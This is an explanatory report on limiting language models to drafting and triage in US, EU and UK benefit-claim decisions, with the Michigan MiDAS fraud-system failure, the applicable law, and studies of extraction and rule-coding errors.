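# Confining language models to drafting and triage while rules or officials decide benefit claims

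## What is the design, and what failure is it meant to prevent?

Public agencies decide millions of claims each year for unemployment insurance, food assistance, health coverage and similar benefits. Some now give part of this work to a language model, which is an AI system trained on text and able to read, summarise and write documents. These agencies commonly let the model summarise a file, draft a letter or flag a case, but not decide the claim. That decision stays with an official, the public employee legally responsible for it, or with a rule engine, which is software that applies fixed, written eligibility rules and always gives the same output for the same inputs.

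The design is meant to prevent a single flaw in a model from causing the same error in every similar claim. Thousands of people could lose benefits that way before anyone notices. Software engineers use the term "blast radius" for the number of people an error can harm, and how badly, before someone finds and stops it. Confining the model to drafting and sorting should keep that radius small.

### The path of a claim

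American unemployment insurance is a good example because states have tried some form of automation at nearly every stage. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a law review article, follows a claim from start to finish. A person who has lost a job files with the state agency and explains how the job ended. The agency notifies the former employer, who may give a different account, for instance that the worker quit without good reason. An official called an adjudicator then decides whether the claimant earned enough during the period that counts and lost the job through no fault of their own. When all goes well, the first payment arrives two to three weeks after filing. If the two accounts conflict, the adjudicator asks one or both sides for more facts, which can take weeks. Either side can appeal to an administrative law judge, who then holds a hearing.

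The earnings question is mostly arithmetic on wage records. The fault question can be easy too, as when the employer does not dispute a layoff. But state law lists reasons a worker may quit and still collect benefits, such as attending certain kinds of training, and someone has to judge whether the claimant's account fits one of them.

Agencies can use a language model at any of these points. At intake, it can help sort cases by urgency, complexity or suspected error, which determines who looks at them and when. During fact-finding, it can extract dates, wages and the stated reason for leaving from letters and forms, or draft questions for the employer. Before the decision, it can summarise the file or write a full decision with reasons for the adjudicator to approve. On appeal, it can summarise the hearing transcript and recommend an outcome, as Nevada intends to do with a Google tool.

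Food assistance (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP) works similarly, with an interview that federal rules normally require and a check of documents on income and residence. But SNAP recipients must prove their eligibility again every six months to two years or more, depending on the state, so the same household encounters any flaw in the process more than once.

### Three versions of the design

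In the rule-engine version, the model prepares inputs and fixed rules decide the claim. The model might find the weekly wage on a pay stub and enter it in a field, and the rule engine then compares that number with the legal limit. Michigan's SNAP agency prepares inputs in a similar way. According to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), the agency uses character-recognition software to scan pay stubs and fill in the figures, which staff can verify afterwards. Automated decisions based on fixed rules are already common. Ho and colleagues note that by May 2024, 48 states could decide applications for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, in real time, and that the process was mostly automatic in 28 of them.

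In the sign-off version, the model writes a draft and an official accepts, edits or rejects it. The official's sign-off gives the draft its legal effect. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide to human oversight of benefits software, describes a wide range of practice, from an official who only says yes or no to a finished recommendation to one who works with the software interactively while forming a judgement. An agency can truthfully describe both as human decisions.

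The approve-only version lets the machine grant or clear a claim on its own but never deny one. Anything that looks like a denial goes to an official, as it did with a predictive model that Wisconsin used on its pandemic backlog. The rationale is that a wrong denial can leave a household without money to live on, while a wrong approval only costs the public money. That difference is real, but a wrong approval can also hurt the household, since an agency that later discovers the mistake may demand the money back.

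Agencies can combine these versions, and most current American examples rely on an official at some stage. That exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it independently, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend ongoing training and monitoring to counter this bias, but acknowledge that existing research does not establish which forms of oversight suit benefit programmes.

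### Why slow work kept errors small

Human adjudication used to limit the spread of errors, more or less by accident. An adjudicator who misunderstands a rule can decide only so many claims in a day, and colleagues may understand the rule correctly or misunderstand it in a different way. Meanwhile, appeals give the agency a chance to spot the problem. A bad instruction from headquarters can mislead a whole staff, but even then the harm grows only as fast as people can work. Software can apply the same mistake to every matching case overnight, so neither the pace of work nor differences between adjudicators limit the harm.

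The same slowness also limited how many people got paid, and during the pandemic this became a disaster of its own. Ho and colleagues report that new unemployment claims rose to between 11 and 33 times their earlier volume. By the federal funding formula, Minnesota would have needed about 4,000 staff, but it had 1,500. Hiring did not help much because formal training took six to eight weeks and competence took far longer. One employee of California's agency still called himself "the new guy" after seventeen years. Experienced staff also had to stop deciding claims so they could teach new hires. The share of first payments that arrived within three weeks fell from roughly 90% to nearly 50%, and about 250,000 people waited more than seventy days.

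The slow human work was not especially accurate either. The US Department of Labor audits a sample of 60 to 100 decisions per state each quarter and expects at least 75% of them to pass. Between 2010 and 2019, states met that standard only 52% of the time. In SNAP, 45% of denials in 2023 were improper. Both measures count procedural faults, such as a poor explanation, along with wrong outcomes, so they overstate the number of people who lost money they were due. Even so, they show that human decisions were often faulty. Automation could well lower the total number of errors, but the remaining errors are dangerous because they are so alike and accumulate so quickly.

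### Michigan's MiDAS

The standard example of that danger predates language models. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million system from private vendors, and used it to find fraud among people who had claimed benefits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from a lawsuit by several of those people, describes the mechanism in detail.

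MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over all thirteen weeks. A worker who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks without work, and would seem to be hiding income. The software then issued a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen paperless correspondence received a generic email telling them to check an online account. The email did not mention fraud, and they had ten days to respond. Since the system looked back over six years, many had stopped receiving benefits long before and had little reason to log in.

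Claimants who did not respond received a default finding of intentional fraud, as did those who gave certain answers. For example, a claimant who ticked "I needed the money" as the reason they believed they were entitled to benefits got a fraud finding, even if they had answered the previous question by denying any intent to deceive. Claimants then owed a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, with interest, and later had their tax refunds and wages seized. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits plus a penalty of $28,380.

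According to the court, a contractor had recommended automation partly because staff thought fraud findings were too punitive and were reluctant to make them. The project set out to remove that reluctance, which had been a safeguard of sorts.

The agency stopped the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, four months after a first group of claimants sued. That November the Department of Labor found that the state had broken federal law, partly by determining claimants' intent without staff to assess it.

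Writers often merge two figures from this episode. About 40,000 people were accused of fraud. A separate review of 22,427 fraud determinations found that 93% were not fraud, overturning 20,965 and upholding 1,462 (Associated Press, 2017). Ho and colleagues apply the 93% to all of the roughly 40,000 people, which would mean about 37,000 false accusations, but the review did not cover that many. Sources also disagree about who conducted the review. Michigan Advance credits the state's Auditor General, while FOX 17 (2016), reporting at the time, attributed it to the unemployment agency itself.

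The following summer, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave a fuller count. It covered 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed, and separated those that software had resolved from those that had also gone to an investigator.

| Review | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, late 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
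| Final review, software resolved the case | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, case went to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A reversal in these percentages meant that the agency could no longer support a finding of fraud. The agency said that most of the people concerned had received benefits to which they were not entitled, but had not intended to cheat. Most of the financial harm still came from the fraud findings, which carried penalties of up to four times the overpayment. The examiners in the later review also overturned every finding that rested only on a claimant's silence, so the reversal rate partly reflects a change of standard.

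The cases that went to investigators may have been stronger to begin with, so the 44% error rate does not prove that human involvement halved the errors. It is also unclear how much human judgement went into these cases. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded that staff who made fraud determinations could do so by following the same "logic trees" as the software. The plaintiffs eventually dropped their claim that people had hardly ever reviewed the cases and argued instead that the review was cursory. The agency's accounts differ on how many determinations were automatic. It estimated about 15% in the litigation, but its press release implies 64%. Whatever the right share, some 10,000 fraud findings that investigators had handled did not hold up on later review.

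MiDAS was a conventional automated system that ran on if-then rules. The rules were bad, and the system spread the error by applying them with perfect consistency. An agency that lets fixed rules decide claims is therefore protected from a language model's unpredictability but not from mistakes in the rules.

Compensating claimants took years. The state agreed to refund $20.8 million after the reviews, and over 8,000 claimants later shared a $20 million settlement. Sutton (2023), writing for a federal appeals court, ruled against the last four plaintiffs and in favour of two agency supervisors because the procedures in those cases had violated no clearly established law. The agency also put people back in charge, and a spokesman told Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) that trained staff now investigate and decide every fraud case.

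### Where the states stood in late 2026

States now make much the same promise about AI. Most were still at an early stage in April 2026, and very few had built AI into their core operations, according to Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026). But benefit agencies have a special reason to hurry. Blake explains in the Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that under a recent federal law, most states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5 to 15% of the cost of benefits. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, and 35 states could owe money based on that year's figures. The rate counts overpayments and underpayments but not wrongful denials, so a state could lower its error rate while turning away more eligible people.

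Michigan uses an AI case reader, MiCARA, to flag possible errors before payment. Nevada has spent about $1 million on software that scores SNAP cases by their risk of error, West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how unemployment insurance applicants submit information. Not all of these tools are language models, and public inventories are probably incomplete. According to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), California reported six high-risk systems across its government in 2026 after reporting none a year earlier.

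Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all say that their SNAP tools assist staff and that people make the decisions. This sign-off can limit the harm from a model's mistake if officials notice it in the first few drafts, because the agency can then fix the tool after only a handful of claimants have suffered. But if officials rubber-stamp the drafts, meaning they approve them without an examination that could have changed the result, the mistake can affect as many people as MiDAS did, even though an official has signed each decision.

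## What does the law require an official to decide?

Whether a signature of that kind satisfies the law depends on the country and the programme. American federal rules mostly concern who decides, and they usually require a civil servant. European Union and British rules focus more on how much the software has already decided by the time a person signs.

### Merit staffing in unemployment insurance

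States that receive federal money to run unemployment insurance must follow merit staffing, which reserves certain work for civil servants who are hired and promoted on ability and protected from political pressure. Congress added the requirement in 1939 because of patronage. Ho and colleagues recount that some benefit payments were arriving weeks late, and that President Roosevelt complained of "incompetent and politically dominated personnel" in some states. The debate was not about software, which is one reason the rule is hard to apply to software now.

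The merit staffing rule does not cover every job in the agency. The Labor Department draws the line using federal contracting policy, which reserves "inherently governmental" work for public employees and lets private firms do much of the rest. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 12-01, Change 2* (2021) classes four tasks as inherently governmental: advising claimants on their eligibility based on their circumstances, analysing facts to decide a claim, making the decision, and supervising the people who do this work. The letter also bars states from using automated systems to determine fraud or overpayments. Ho and colleagues think this ban was probably a response to failures like Michigan's.

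They also think the four reserved tasks appear to rule out most AI assistance. A chatbot that tells a claimant whether she qualifies is giving advice, and a tool that works through a case for an adjudicator is analysing facts. But the letter quotes a federal contracting rule that giving officials advice or recommendations is not normally inherently governmental work, so an agency could argue that a draft decision is only a recommendation. The obvious reply is that a draft that weighs the worker's account against the employer's has already analysed the facts, and if the official only signs it, no civil servant has done so. The letter leaves this open, so much then depends on what the official does with the draft.

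The U.S. Department of Labor was more permissive in an older handbook, sent to states in 2012 and quoted by Ho and colleagues. The department accepted that some states decide certain issues from a claimant's answers alone, "without adjudicator intervention". These issues are usually whether the claimant was available for work and looked for it. An adjudicator must step in unless the facts lead to only one conclusion. The department had already defined such automated determinations in an earlier edition.

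The single-conclusion test is easy to apply at the extremes. A claimant who reports spending the whole week in hospital was not available for work. A claimant who turned down a night shift because she had no childcare may or may not have been available, depending on state law and what other work she could have accepted. Ho and colleagues expect the line between such cases to be very difficult to enforce. A language model could make it even harder, because a confident summary of an ambiguous answer may make only one conclusion seem possible.

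An agency can partly reconcile the two documents. The 2021 letter is mainly about contractors and rescinds no earlier guidance, so automated decisions on simple issues may still be allowed, except for fraud and overpayments. However, a cautious state lawyer would notice that the letter reserves eligibility determinations to merit staff, with no exception for simple ones.

The letter was still in force in 2026. The U.S. Department of Labor listed it as active in July, and none of the ten most recent letters on the department's website in November, up to *UIPL 01-27*, dealt with merit staffing. But the department dropped the requirement for a related programme, the public job-placement service, from October. It had concluded that the law behind that service gave it no power to require merit staff, according to its *Announcing the Publication of the Wagner-Peyser Act Employment Service Staffing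 Final Rule* (2026). That reasoning would be harder to apply to unemployment insurance, because the statute for that programme mentions "personnel standards on a merit basis".

### Food assistance

In SNAP, only merit staff may interview applicants or certify them, which means deciding whether they qualify and for how much. A contractor may not even enter data in a field that could affect eligibility. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024) attributes this caution to past problems with private contractors that cost the federal government money and harmed many households.

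Software already does some things that a contractor may not. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) lists examples that the federal agency has acknowledged, all subject to the merit-staffing rules. In Georgia, a bot fills in recertification cases and flags mismatches, and a merit worker then reviews the case and recertifies the household. In Illinois and New Mexico, bots process periodic reports on their own if the household reports no change. In Texas, a bot checks cases against death records, and if it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it updates the case so that a notice of adverse action goes out. Deciding that a dead person no longer qualifies takes no judgement, but an error in the records would matter a great deal to the household.

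These bots follow fixed rules. A state that wants to use AI, including software that learns from data, needs federal approval first. Its request must explain how the tool would affect the duties of merit staff and how the state would limit bias, monitor accuracy and, if a household appeals, audit the tool's individual actions.

Ho and colleagues found that a federally commissioned study interpreted the SNAP regulation as requiring a merit worker to make "the final decision on every case", although the regulation does not contain those words. An official could meet that standard by accepting a prepared case at a glance. Michigan told Michigan Advance that its staff make all case decisions, which may therefore satisfy the rule however little of each case they examine.

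In March 2025, the Office of Personnel Management's *Certifying the Use of a Merit Personnel System* (2025) withdrew guidance, less than a year old, that had limited states to government personnel in programmes of this kind. States may now choose their own staffing method unless another law restricts them. SNAP has such a law, but the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) announced a review of how that law fits with the new policy and invited states to propose trials in which other staff certify households. The merit requirement still stands, but states can now propose exceptions. Although the trials concern staff rather than software, they could matter for drafting tools too, because a contractor's employee might lack the job protection that makes it easier for a civil servant to refuse to sign a drafted decision.

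### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a benefit denial does. The exception most relevant to a benefits agency allows EU or national law to authorise automated decisions if that law includes suitable safeguards. Germany's social code, for example, permits fully automatic decisions if nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it, a condition close to the American single-conclusion test.

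Read literally, Article 22 would not apply once a human signs the decision. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led to refusal almost every time. The judges worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation if it had not decided anything, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

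It is uncertain how far this applies to a benefits office. SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and the score was a probability about future behaviour, whereas a drafting tool may belong to the agency and produce only text. The closest parallel is a fraud-risk score on which officials rely. A recommended denial that officials nearly always sign is almost as close, since the official contributes just as little. A plain chronology of the file is harder to call a decision. The override rate, meaning the share of recommendations that officials reject, could become evidence in a dispute over whether a tool's output counts as a decision. A low rate would not prove much by itself, because officials would seldom need to reject the advice of an accurate tool.

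### The AI Act and its exemption for preparatory work

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for the providers and users of AI systems. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, though, because an official can meet it and still not have time to open the file.

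A drafting tool might be exempt from these duties. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exemption can cover a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, checks for departures from earlier decision patterns, or only prepares for an assessment. The Act's explanatory recitals mention sorting incoming documents, searching files, translating, and improving the language of an existing draft.

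Software that copies a wage from a pay stub fits this description fairly well, as does a tool that tidies up a letter the official wrote. A model that drafts a denial is a more doubtful fit. It prepares for the official's assessment only in that it comes first, and its purpose is to propose an outcome and the reasons for it. An agency would struggle to show that such a draft has no material influence. Summaries are harder to classify because their influence depends on whether the official also reads the file.

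The exemption never applies to profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Most tools that rank claimants by their risk of fraud should therefore not qualify. For other tools, the provider makes the first assessment and must document it, so a vendor that wants to sell its tool will often be the first to decide that the tool is merely preparatory.

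The Act as passed set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as benefits, so an agency has to confirm which date applies. The original text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

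### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came about through profiling. Ministers may issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

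A purely formal sign-off should not satisfy the law. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, took that position in guidance on AI that predates the Act. It expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all available information and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

But failing the test does not necessarily make the decision unlawful. The 2025 Act lets organisations make most solely automated decisions, provided that they inform the person, let them respond and contest the outcome, and offer human intervention. The limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, which particularly affects disability benefits. The Social Security Act 1998 also allows a computer to make British social security decisions, as long as an official is responsible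 for its operation. An agency that describes a rubber-stamped denial as a human decision may therefore be withholding safeguards that it would have to provide if it acknowledged that the decision was automated.

### Why a signed error is hard to undo

An official's signature also affects what a claimant can do about a mistake. Officials called referees decide unemployment appeals in Nevada. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney with Nevada Legal Services, explains in Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* that a district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's on questions of fact. If the state's planned Google tool invents a fact and the referee adopts it, the court may be unable to overturn the decision.

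This deference has limits. Nevada's unemployment statute makes findings of fact conclusive only if evidence supports them and there was no fraud, and a Board of Review can reconsider a case before it goes to court. Invented facts may therefore be easier to correct than subtler errors. Suppose an employer testifies that a worker missed three shifts without giving notice, and the worker testifies that she texted her supervisor each time. If the draft adds a fourth absence that nobody mentioned, a court could reject it for lack of evidence. But if the draft omits the texts and finds that she gave no notice, the employer's testimony supports that finding. The court would probably let it stand, assuming that the referee heard both witnesses and believed the employer, when the referee may have missed the omission.

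The usual reason for deferring to a referee is that the referee heard the witnesses and so is better placed to judge them. That reason is weaker if a model wrote the findings, but the rule of deference does not change. Matthew Dahl, a Yale doctoral student who studies legal AI tools, told Gizmodo that it may also be difficult to find out later where an error came from.

The U.S. Department of Labor letter cites federal contracting policy as a guide to which adjudication work may go to outsiders. One factor is whether an official would review the matter afresh on appeal. If the same test is applied to a drafting tool, the tool is more dangerous at the appeal stage than at the first decision, because a dissatisfied claimant can still take the first decision to a new hearing.

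### The case for keeping generated text out

Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) would go further than requiring a proper review. In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, they see a strong case for excluding the output of language models from administrative decisions.

Pasquale and Malgieri begin with a hypothetical system that scores disability claims by how closely their wording resembles that of successful past claims. A claimant might need 100 points. A medical note that she can walk might subtract 50, or only 25 if it adds that she needs a walker and can walk only 300 feet. With enough data, the software would find exceptions to this adjustment and then exceptions to those, until nobody could explain the total. The agency might then ask a language model to write up the result in the style of earlier decisions. Pasquale and Malgieri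 object that this text would only imitate a justification. Due process requires the agency to identify the grounds for its action, and they argue that a system built to predict the next word cannot do so reliably.

The objection is convincing for explanations written after the fact. If a score settles the claim and a model then writes the reasons, those reasons are not why the claimant lost, and a model that writes better would only make this harder to detect. Reasons written this way also fall short of *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the US Supreme Court gave welfare recipients a right to a hearing before their benefits stop and called for the decision-maker to state the reasons and evidence behind the decision.

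The point about next-word prediction is weaker. How a model produces text does not determine whether it picks the right legal ground for a set of facts, and an agency can test that on cases whose answers it knows. Models have also become much better at sustained reasoning since 2024. In the sign-off version, the official is supposed to check the draft against the file and adopt its reasons only if they are sound. If the official does so, a person has identified the grounds. The objection is stronger if the official skips that check. Even a diligent official may miss flaws by not drafting the reasons, since people sometimes discover that their reasons do not work when they have to write them out.

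Ho and colleagues argue for assistance that agencies have properly evaluated. They want benchmarks that show whether a human or an automated system poses the greater risk of wrongly depriving someone of benefits. Many state decisions failed federal quality audits before the pandemic, so human performance is not a high standard. Amy Perez, a co-author of the article, told Gizmodo that agencies should adopt such tools only after establishing that they are "as good as or better than a human". Comparing tools with human performance is a good answer to a blanket ban, which would also harm people by leaving them to wait. It is a less complete answer to the demand for reasons, because a tool that performs very well on average can still give a claimant the wrong ground for her denial, and she needs the right one to appeal.

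Pasquale and Malgieri themselves would let a scoring system speed up awards without written reasons when claims are urgent and apparently strong. The US Social Security Administration already uses text-matching software to find applicants who report certain grave illnesses, such as an aggressive brain cancer, and to fast-track their claims. Of the about 1.04 million people who applied for disability insurance in 1998, 36% succeeded at first and 59% in the end, so more than 200,000 probably received their benefits late. Their exception is close to the approve-only version of the design, and it suits disability benefits better than unemployment insurance. An unemployment insurance decision can also affect what the employer owes, according to the U.S. Department of Labor handbook, so an employer may need the reasons for an award in order to contest it.

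## If fixed rules decide, which model errors still get through?

Letting a rule engine decide claims eliminates some model errors, but others still get through because the engine applies its rules to whatever facts the model supplies, true or false.

### From document to decision

The model first reads a document, such as a pay stub, and fills in fields for the employer, gross pay, hours and pay period. Validation software then checks the fields, for example that the pay is a positive number. Next, the rule engine converts the pay into a monthly income, compares it with the legal limit and calculates the benefit. Finally, a model or a template drafts a notice to the household with the outcome and the reasons.

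The rules engine is dependable. It gives the same result for the same inputs, and it cannot award more than the legal maximum if the rules contain that maximum. An auditor can also trace each figure to the field and the rule that produced it.

Language models can make mistakes in calculations that a correctly written rule engine would get right. In 2025 Ho and colleagues asked Florida's unemployment chatbot whether total earnings of $7,000 were enough for a claimant who had earned $3,000 in the best quarter. The chatbot correctly said that total earnings must reach 1.5 times the best quarter, or $4,500 in this case, but then concluded that $7,000 fell short.

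Engines also reliably handle exceptions that have their own exceptions, which are common in benefits law. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper by the developers of an eligibility engine, reports that leading models make systematic errors on these chains of exceptions, while the engine matched the benchmark's answers in every domain. The developers have an interest in that result, but it is unsurprising. The paper attributes the perfect match to the engine carrying out the rules as written, so the match doesn't show that the rules state the law correctly.

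### A fortnightly wage read as a weekly one

Suppose a mother of two applies for SNAP. Her pay stub shows $900 for two weeks' work, 60 hours at $15 an hour. Federal rules multiply two-week pay by 2.15 to get monthly income, so hers is $1,935. If the limit for her household is $2,900, she passes the income test.

Now suppose the model enters the right amount but records the pay period as weekly. The engine uses the weekly multiplier, 4.3, and calculates an income of $3,870. It then denies the claim by applying a correct rule to the wrong income. Whether anyone catches the mistake depends on which checks the agency runs.

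| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the pay a positive number? | Passes |
| Does "$900" appear on the pay stub? | Passes |
| Is $900 a plausible weekly wage? | Passes |
| Are 60 hours plausible for one week? | Flags the case if the upper limit is, say, 50 |
| Do the printed dates match a weekly pay period? | Flags the case, since they span 14 days |
| Do the employer's quarterly wage reports match? | Flags the case: $5,850 reported, $11,700 implied |
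| Does the claimant confirm the amount and the pay period? | Probably catches the error |

The $900 in this example is real, but the model has misunderstood what it refers to, so a check that looks only at the number will pass it. Matching the text against the source would also miss this error, but it is still worthwhile because it catches invented text. In *What Are the Facts?* (2025), researchers used a model to extract factual statements from criminal court opinions and found that it occasionally made up text. Verifying each extract against the original eliminated the inventions.

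A second reading by a model may not help either. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) tested this by planting errors in a table of data extracted for a research review and asking a model to find them. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed both a swap of two columns and a swap of two rows, and it cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries. This was a small test of one model, and newer ones may do better. An agency can test a newer model by planting its own errors, including real figures in the wrong field.

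Wage records are a better check because they come from outside the file. But employers report wages quarterly, so a new job may not appear for months, and a mismatch can have an innocent explanation. A mismatch is therefore worth asking the claimant about, but it is a poor reason to deny the claim. MiDAS harmed claimants by treating such mismatches as signs of fraud.

If that question asked only whether she earns $900, the mother would say yes, but she would probably spot the mistake if it asked whether she earns $900 every week. She has another chance to catch it if the denial notice prints "$900 a week, or $3,870 a month", but a notice that only mentions excess income gives her nothing to check. The agency should copy these figures directly from the engine so that a model drafting the notice cannot change or omit them.

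Some misreadings never lead to a denial. If she earned $500 a fortnight, the same mistake would raise her recorded income from $1,075 to $2,150. She would still be under the limit but would receive less food assistance than she was due, perhaps without finding out. With the opposite mistake, reading weekly pay as fortnightly, the agency would overpay her and she could end up owing it money.

The model can repeat the same misreading across many claims. If a large payroll company prints the pay period in an unusual place, the model may misread the pay stubs of everyone whose employer uses that company. The rules engine would then apply its rules to incorrect information for all of them.

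### How often models get the facts wrong

The closest test of this design comes from tax law. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) used 100 invented cases to test whether models could help work out how much tax someone owed under nine sections of the US tax code. People had already translated the law and the facts of each case into a programming language, and software solves every case using those translations. The researchers then gave models five similar solved cases as examples and had them translate the facts, while the human-written rules calculated the tax. An answer counted as right only if it matched the correct amount to the nearest dollar.

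| Method | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 calculates the tax from the text of the law | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 translates both the law and the facts into code | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 translates the facts, human-written rules calculate | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| The same, if two attempts agree | 84 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 translates the facts, human-written rules calculate | 87 | 8 | 5 |
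| The same, if GPT-4.1's own calculation agrees | 47 | 0 | 53 |

Fixed rules reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 24 to 9. Since the rules were correct and the software did the arithmetic, the remaining nine must have come from how the model represented the facts. The same kind of error put the mother's income at $3,870.

A benefits agency's figure could be higher or lower than nine per cent. An agency might do better because translating a case into code is harder than filling in a form, and models have improved since the study. But the study's cases were short, clean text, whereas claimants send in crooked photographs of pay stubs. The researchers also used a version of the law edited to remove ambiguity, which no agency can do.

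Requiring two attempts to agree removed only a third of GPT-5's errors, presumably because the model often made the same mistake twice. Comparing two different methods left no wrong answers for GPT-4.1, but it also left more than half the cases without an answer, and an agency would need staff to decide those. With GPT-5, the same comparison still let five errors through.

The number of errors is also a poor measure of harm. Jurayj and colleagues estimated the average cost per case, counting overpaid tax, penalties and the expense of handling unanswered cases another way. The average was about $16 for GPT-5 and $248 for GPT-4.1, although the two models made almost the same number of errors. The GPT-4.1 estimate is very uncertain because a few large mistakes can dominate the average. An agency should measure how much money each misreading costs a household, as well as how many fields are wrong.

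*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) gives a rougher indication of the workload. It evaluated a model's checks of about 7,000 fields in 200 applications. On average, 76% of the checks needed no human intervention, and the other 24% would amount to about eight fields per application. The 76% includes checks with obvious errors, such as a misplaced digit, so it is not an accuracy rate. Some of the model's errors were harder to spot, including failures to notice real mistakes in an application.

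An agency can reduce wrong entries by letting the model leave a field undecided. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026) describes a similar approach at the German central bank, where the system sends ambiguous documents to a person rather than risk accepting an ineligible security, and so misses some eligible ones. That caution suits a bank, but the equivalent in a benefits office would be to treat every unclear pay stub as a failed income test, which would deny claims because the model was uncertain. The agency should instead hold a claim with a doubtful field for an official, even though the household then has to wait.

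A model that reads documents accurately still cannot supply facts that are missing from the file. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a tool that compares case documents with the caseworker's entries before payment. He assumed that it could detect a wage copied incorrectly from a pay stub, but not income from a job the applicant never disclosed. Under these assumptions, the tool alone brought 19 of 27 jurisdictions below the 6% error-rate threshold for federal charges. All 27 fell below it when he assumed the tool could also detect undisclosed information. The detection rates are guesses, and the simulation does not measure wrongful denials, but the results suggest that accurate reading would not be enough for several states to avoid the charges.

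### When a model writes the rules

So far we have assumed that the rules are correct. But someone has to translate hundreds of pages of policy into code, and agencies may want a model to do that too.

A small error in how Indiana's chatbot described the earnings requirement could change who appeared to qualify. Ho and colleagues found that in August 2024 its answer listed a requirement of $4,200 in earnings during the base period, the twelve months that count, with at least $2,500 in a single quarter. The state's handbook, which the chatbot linked to, requires the $2,500 to come from the last six months of the period. A worker who earned $1,500 in each of the last three quarters meets the handbook's test, with $4,500 in total and $3,000 in the last six months, but fails the chatbot's version because she didn't earn $2,500 in any single quarter.

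By July 2025 the chatbot answered ten of eleven test questions correctly. While the error lasted, it could mislead only people who asked the chatbot, whereas the same error in a rule engine would have denied benefits to every worker with that pattern of earnings.

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes experiments at Georgetown University on turning SNAP and Medicaid policy into code, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one experiment, the team gave the model state policy manuals and asked it to summarise or explain who was eligible. The 228 answers were mostly accurate but often incomplete. Those about Georgia's SNAP programme scored 85% for accuracy and 35% for completeness. This is dangerous for anyone writing rules, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit an exemption.

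The team next wrote a template listing the rules that a SNAP system needs and had the model fill in the values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without the policy manuals, it got every income and asset limit wrong. When it could search them, it got nearly everything right. One exception was how long Georgia households can receive benefits before they must renew. The relevant passage was missing from the database, and the model gave an answer anyway.

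In the last experiment, the model had to write a program to decide whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. The team gave it a policy excerpt they had checked for completeness and tried three approaches. A short prompt produced a program that gave incorrect results, and detailed instructions produced a partly correct one. In the third approach, the model wrote a summary, then an outline of the logic, then the code, but the program did not run.

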